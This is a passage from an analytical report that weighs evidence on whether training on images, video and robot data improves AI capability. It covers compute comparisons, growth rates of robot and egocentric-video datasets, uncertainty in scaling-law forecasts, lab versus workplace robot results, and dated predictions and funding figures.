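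If that holds up, it weakens the case that images help because they show the physical world. The gains from images in *More Than Seeing* appeared where a model has to keep track of an arrangement and update it. Sorting a sequence and following a list of moves in a game require the same thing. A program could write billions of tokens about stacks of blocks, with every move checked, for a tiny fraction of the cost of processing 75 billion tokens of web documents with their images. A fair test would add one more model to each of Wu's pairs, trained on such exercises instead of images. If that model gained the same 4 or 5 points on spatial problems, the gains would come from practice at tracking changes, which generated text could provide at much lower cost than images.

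Abstract data may help less than images. It suits skills whose rules a programmer can write down, whereas Wu's models improved on 15 benchmarks that the images were not designed for. A model trained on brackets may also lose its early advantage once it has trained on enough text, since text contains many examples of the same operations. The results so far come from small models, where an early advantage is easiest to see, but the evidence for images has the same limitation.

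### How small these models are

Each run's compute is calculated using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The table compares the largest runs in this section with some others.

| Training run | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, both studies | 3 billion | 325 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Tong and colleagues, text and visual data | 1.5 billion | 1.04 trillion | 9 × 10²¹ |
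| RoboJEPA's largest predictor | 8 billion | – | 9.5 × 10²² |
| Llama, the 65-billion-parameter model of 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| A run that would use up public text | – | 400 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The largest of these language models used about a tenth as much compute as a robot's world model and less than a fiftieth as much as an open language model from three years earlier. WOVEN uses larger pretrained models but trains them on only thousands of additional examples.

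The models' small size limits what the experiments can detect. Wu's best models solve about half of a set of school word problems and a quarter of the harder ones. They cannot write a long proof or manage a large program, so the experiments would miss any benefit of visual data that appears mainly in difficult, many-step reasoning. Results on long Blocksworld plans hint that small models may not show such a benefit, since the models trained with images solved none until they reached 874 million parameters.

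The gap could just as well close as models grow. With text alone, the padded models improved from 15% to 40% on spatial problems, and a much larger model might learn from text nearly everything the small one learned from pictures. The gaps measured at six model sizes ranged from below zero to 9 points in one study and from about 1 to 4 points in most of the other, and they rose and fell too irregularly to favour either possibility.

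Training after pretraining could change the answer again. Tong's and Wu's groups evaluated base models, which have had no reinforcement learning on gradable problems. Practice on thousands of planning problems might widen a small advantage in keeping track of objects, or it might teach the text-only model the same skill within hours.

Developers of frontier models already train on images as well as text, so larger versions of the mixed model exist, but outsiders don't have matching models trained with the images blanked out. Training such a pair at the size of the 2023 Llama model would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the compute at which training would use up all public text. Repeating the experiment with video instead of still images, and testing both models on mathematics, coding and planning problems posed in words, would test the proposal directly.

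## Forecasting from these results

Until somebody trains such a pair, forecasters have to use indirect evidence, such as how fast the datasets are growing, how much compute developers use for robot models, and curves fitted to small training runs. They can extend these trends a little way with some confidence. Using them to predict when general AI will improve takes several more steps, most of which have little evidence behind them.

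### How fast the datasets are growing

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) and *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) list the main collections of robot recordings and egocentric video. The table combines some of their figures with totals from developers' announcements, including those for GR00T 2, a world-action model that Nvidia presented in November 2026. It also includes the web video collection in *HumanNet* (2026).

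| Date | Collection | Hours | Kind of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ego4D | 3,670 | egocentric video |
| October 2024 | π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | over 10,000 | teleoperation |
| 2025 | Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | egocentric video |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | over 270,000 | mostly hand-held or hand-worn devices |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | about 500,000 | mostly hand-held or hand-worn devices |
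| May 2026 | HumanNet | 1 million | web video, over 800,000 hours of it egocentric |
| August 2026 | Dyna-2 | over 1 million | egocentric video |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2, human video | 402,730 | egocentric video |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2, robot data | 23,500 | teleoperation |

If a collection of H₁ hours is followed t months later by one of H₂ hours, the doubling time is

t · ln 2 / ln(H₂ / H₁)

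The egocentric part of HumanNet has 218 times as many hours as Ego4D and came about 47 months later, counting from the middle of 2022. That gives a doubling time of about six months, but other pairs of rows give very different doubling times.

| What is counted | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video | Ego4D | HumanNet | about 6 months |
| Egocentric video, leaving out web video | Ego4D | Egocentric-100K | 7 to 9 months |
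| Teleoperation only | π0 | GR00T 2 | at least 20 months |
| Teleoperation, then hand-held devices | π0 | GEN-1 | about 3 months |

"Robot data" therefore doubles every three months or every 20 months, depending on whether it includes recordings made without a robot. The faster figure depends entirely on companies' counts of their own private recordings. The estimates for human video depend less on such counts, and would not change if Nvidia and Dyna Robotics were wrong about their totals. But growth in human video may have slowed. At a six-month doubling time, a collection of about two million hours should have appeared by November 2026, but no later collection is clearly larger than HumanNet.

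The largest collections are also unusual. Nvidia trained DreamDojo, a world model for robots, on 44,000 hours of human video, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. The training set in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026) has 30,012 hours.

### What counts as an hour

Some collections count an hour once for every camera, as RoboJEPA's larger total does. Amirian and colleagues note that Ego-Exo4D's 1,286 hours include only 221 from the wearer's point of view. The EgoVerse paper gives 1,362 hours, while the project's website gives 4,003. The "100K" in HubEgo-100K is a target, and the first release has 10,124 hours.

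Filtering removes more data. *Ego Guidance* (2026) kept 230 hours of DROID, about two-thirds of the dataset, after dropping failed attempts and recordings with no motion or no valid labels. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) used only 1,479 hours from six human-video collections whose published totals exceed 14,000 hours, although its developers may not have tried to use everything.

New hours also add less variety as a collection grows. When Amirian and colleagues put their recordings in random order, only about 3% of the contributors and 2% of the nouns first appeared in the last tenth of the hours. Since robots benefit more from new places and tasks than from repetition, doubling the hours less than doubles the useful data.

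TMTPost reports that about a million hours of usable robot data exist, while leading companies estimate they need around 100 million. Human video would grow from one million to 100 million hours by late 2029 if it doubled every six months, or by 2031 if it doubled every nine months. Teleoperation data, starting from 23,500 hours and doubling every 20 months, would take about 20 years to reach 100 million. Robot recordings cost 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so 100 million hours would cost 50 to 100 billion yuan, or roughly $7 billion to $14 billion.

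Skill grows more slowly than hours of data. In the Open-HumanWAM experiments, success on the hardest test rose by 10.7 points when human video increased tenfold. A tenfold increase takes 20 months at the faster rate and 30 months at the slower one, so the test score would rise by about 4 to 6 points a year. If data grows exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress is steady at best, and it slows once data growth is no longer exponential.

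### Training compute

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 robot models that developers had tested on real manipulation tasks. In August 2025, the training compute trend for the largest of these models was about 1% of the trend for frontier AI models. The table also includes the largest RoboJEPA predictor and, for comparison, two language models.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's |
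|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2-X, a VLA | October 2023 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 0.12% |
| GR00T N1.5, a VLA | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.12% |
| Cosmos-Predict1, a world model adapted to robot data | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.28% |
| RoboJEPA's largest predictor | October 2026 | 9.5 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Most of the compute behind the robot models went into learning language and images. Epoch AI counts all the compute used to train any parameters that affect the robot's actions, so RT-2-X's total includes the compute of the vision-language model it started from. The largest amount used specifically for robot training was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T N1.5. More than a year later, RoboJEPA's predictor used about the same amount.

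The compute gap between robot manipulation models and frontier language models is not closing by itself. Epoch AI's trend line for robot manipulation rose about 4.5-fold a year between 2018 and 2025, while the compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These estimates are incomplete, because Epoch AI could not estimate the compute of most robot models to within one and a half orders of magnitude and left out many, including Google's Gemini Robotics.

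Epoch AI argues that a lack of compute is not holding robots back, since many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that train much larger models of other kinds. If data and hardware improved, those laboratories could quickly use much more compute to train robot models. This catch-up would happen only once, and a hundredfold increase would equal about three years of growth at the frontier's usual rate.

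The size of the datasets limits how much compute developers can use well. If the text rule of 20 training tokens per parameter also held for video, a million hours sampled at four frames a second (3.7 trillion tokens) would suit a model with about 180 billion parameters and a training run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute. Under this rule, compute rises with the square of the data, so 100 million hours would support about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly as much as all usable public text would. Both compute estimates are probably too high, because neighbouring frames contain much of the same information.

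### How an error in the exponent grows

A forecaster who wants to know what a much larger run would achieve has to extend a fitted curve. Relative to the largest run so far, a power law gives the error above the floor, R, as

R(C) = R₀ · (C / C₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is now that run's compute and R₀ is its error above the floor. If the true exponent differs from the fitted one by d, the forecast is wrong by a factor of (C / C₀)^d. Suppose the fitted exponent is 0.20, the true one could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and R₀ is 1.

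| True exponent | Error at 10 times the compute | Error at 100 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 102 times |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 32 times |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 16 times |

After a tenfold increase in compute, the highest forecast of the error is 26% above the lowest. After a hundredfold increase, it is 58% above. The forecasts differ much more on the compute needed to halve the error, which ranges from 16 to 102 times the present amount. A company that budgets for the middle case could need three times as much.

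An uncertainty of this size can easily arise from a small experiment. Take five runs evenly spaced over two orders of magnitude, with results that scatter by about 7% around the line. The standard error of the fitted line at a point x, measured in orders of magnitude, is

s · √(1/n + (x − m)² / S)

where s is the scatter, n is the number of runs, m is their average position and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. At the largest run this comes to about 5%, and two orders of magnitude further on it is 14%. With so few runs, the 95% range at that distance is a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

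This calculation assumes that the formula has the right shape, and that assumption matters more. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the curve that Zholus and colleagues prefer for RoboJEPA predicts that the error will fall by about 0.005, while the ordinary power law predicts about 0.018.

Small experiments can rank two sources of data in the wrong order, which could lead a developer to invest in the wrong one. In the Open-HumanWAM tests, Ma and colleagues found that when scenes changed, robot recordings were slightly better than human video at 100 hours of each, but human video was better from 500 hours upwards. In unchanged scenes, the advantage of human video grew from 2.2 points at 100 hours to 7.3 at 5,000 hours.

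### From prediction error to task success

Even a perfect forecast of a model's prediction error would not give the robot's success rate. Suppose a task has ten steps and the robot must get all of them right. Cutting the failure rate per step from 10% to 5% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60%, but cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the chance only from 82% to 90%. The same proportional improvement in the model can therefore raise the robot's success rate by very different amounts, and the steps in real tasks also vary in difficulty.

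In HumanScale, pretraining on 5,000 hours of human video lowered the error in predicting robot actions by 35% on tasks the model later practised and by 24% on tasks it did not. On a real robot, the reported gains in success were larger in unfamiliar conditions (90%) than in familiar ones (52.5%). The larger fall in error did not coincide with the larger rise in success, though the two sets of tests used different tasks and are not strictly comparable.

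A forecaster therefore has to measure the conversion from error to success again for each new robot, recipe or set of tasks.

### From the laboratory to an open setting

Developers choose which tasks to report, and that choice can account for much of the result. GR00T 2 succeeded in 40% of attempts at 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. The figure rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. But according to Nvidia's documentation, as reported in Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), the company picked the 50 from tasks on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. If, for example, Nvidia had started with 100 tasks and the model had averaged 40% on the rejected half after five demonstrations, the average for all 100 would be about 68%.

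Simulated tests are not conclusive either. Nvidia trained a model on increasing shares of its human video, from none to all, and tested it on 72 tasks. According to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), success rose from 64% to 77% when a video model simulated the results, and from 50% to 70% on the real robot. The simulation correctly showed an improvement but overstated the success rate by 14 points with no human video and by 7 points with all of it.

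Some developers have begun to publish results from workplaces. TMTPost reports that Apollo 2, a humanoid robot running Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Germany and Hungary with 96% success. At that rate, a robot that sorted 500 parts in a shift would fail about 20 times. Google has not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many parts the robot handled or how fast it worked. Dyna Robotics (2026) says that Dyna-2 passed 87% of the time at one customer's site, compared with 46% for its previous model, and that pretraining on more human video raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%. Dyna's figures are the kind a forecaster needs, but they come from a press release, and no outsider has checked them.

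### From physical skill to general cognition

The evidence is weakest on whether progress in robotics implies progress in reasoning. SIMA 2 and Lumo-1 both scored lower on question-answering tests after training on physical tasks, and adding images improved reasoning in words on spatial problems by only a few points.

Recent progress has come from general models instead. In November 2026 Anthropic's general model Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to TMTPost. Anthropic says this exceeds the scores of most systems built specifically to control robots. Xiaomi's specialised model succeeded in 13.9% of attempts, although it and Fable 5.2 may have been tested under different conditions. The same month, OpenAI closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its core research group.

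Some people who build these systems expect this direction to continue. Ethan He, who worked on Nvidia's Cosmos world model and then led development of xAI's video generator, argues in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next* that video models get their intelligence mainly from language models, not from training on video. Robotics has so far been only weakly linked to frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), because robot developers use small vision-language models and mostly try to scale their own models on their own data. If frontier models can now control robots, physical skill could improve quickly without any new robot data, and a forecaster who tracked only robot datasets would miss the improvement.

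### A baseline for general capability

To claim that video has become a new driver of progress, a forecaster needs to know how fast AI would have improved without it. One starting point is a general capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so the forecaster can plot the best score over time.

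Suppose such an index has been rising by 10 points a year. If developers add video and the index starts to rise by 13 points a year, video may be responsible. But if gains from text and reasoning tasks would otherwise have slowed to 7 points a year, the same 3 points from video would only keep the index rising at 10. A steady trend could therefore mean that video added nothing or that growth would have slowed without it.

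Even a visible rise would be hard to explain, because developers also change their compute and training methods with each release. Epoch AI finds that language and vision models used similar amounts of compute before 2020, but language models have since used far more than vision-only models. The largest models are now multimodal. Developers rarely say how much of their training data is video, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from other factors. Comparing developers does not solve this, because Google, for example, may have better access to YouTube than its rivals but also has different chips, methods and researchers.

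An index made mostly of written questions would also miss improvements in physical skill. No comparable index exists for video and world models. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it could not use benchmark scores to find the video generators, so it relied on users' preferences. The Beijing Academy's November 2026 evaluation, with 158 measures, could become a standard, but one round of results is not enough to show a trend.

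### Dated forecasts

Few people have made predictions about world models and robots that are precise enough to check.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Villalobos and colleagues | developers use up high-quality text by 2024 | wrong, and the group revised it in 2024 |
| March 2026 | Alexandre LeBrun, AMI Labs | within six months, every company will call itself a world-model company to raise money | partly right |
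| October 2026 | Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree | a breakthrough in physical AI may come in one to three years | open until October 2029 |
| November 2026 | Jim Fan, Nvidia | Nvidia releases GR00T 2's weights in December 2026 | due within weeks |

LeBrun's prediction, reported by Financial Express, was partly a joke about fashion. "Every company" was an exaggeration, but he was right that the term would become more popular, though that isn't evidence that the method works. By June, LeCun was saying that "world model" was "quickly becoming a buzzword", according to ABC News, and in November alone TMTPost counted new world models or related systems from Baidu, Nvidia, Huawei and XPeng.

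Wang did not say what would count as a breakthrough, so his forecast will be hard to judge even in 2029. A more useful version would name a success rate, such as 80%, on household tasks chosen by someone other than the developer, in homes the robot had never entered. LeCun's hope that researchers will be convinced within five years is similarly vague, because it concerns what researchers believe rather than what a system can do.

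Financial forecasts have exact numbers but depend on many assumptions besides technical progress. TMTPost cites a forecast by Grand View Research, a market research firm, that the physical AI market will grow from about $82 billion in 2025 to $960 billion in 2033. It also cites Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, who expects companies to sell 1.4 billion robots a year by 2050 for $25 trillion, or about $18,000 each.

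### Money committed

Financial Express lists funding of $1.03 billion for AMI Labs, $1 billion for Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and $13 million for a smaller company, SpAItial. These total about $2 billion, less than a third of what willdepue estimates AI laboratories spend on outside data in a year. ABC News reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. By this measure, investors still expect far more from language models, though these totals leave out what established companies such as Google and Nvidia spend on world models from their own budgets.

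Investors may fund a company even if they think it will probably fail. AMI Labs was valued at about $4.5 billion after its funding round. If success would make the company worth $350 billion and failure would make it worth nothing, investors at that price would break even with a 1.3% chance of success. They may think the chance is much higher, but a forecaster can't tell from the price alone.
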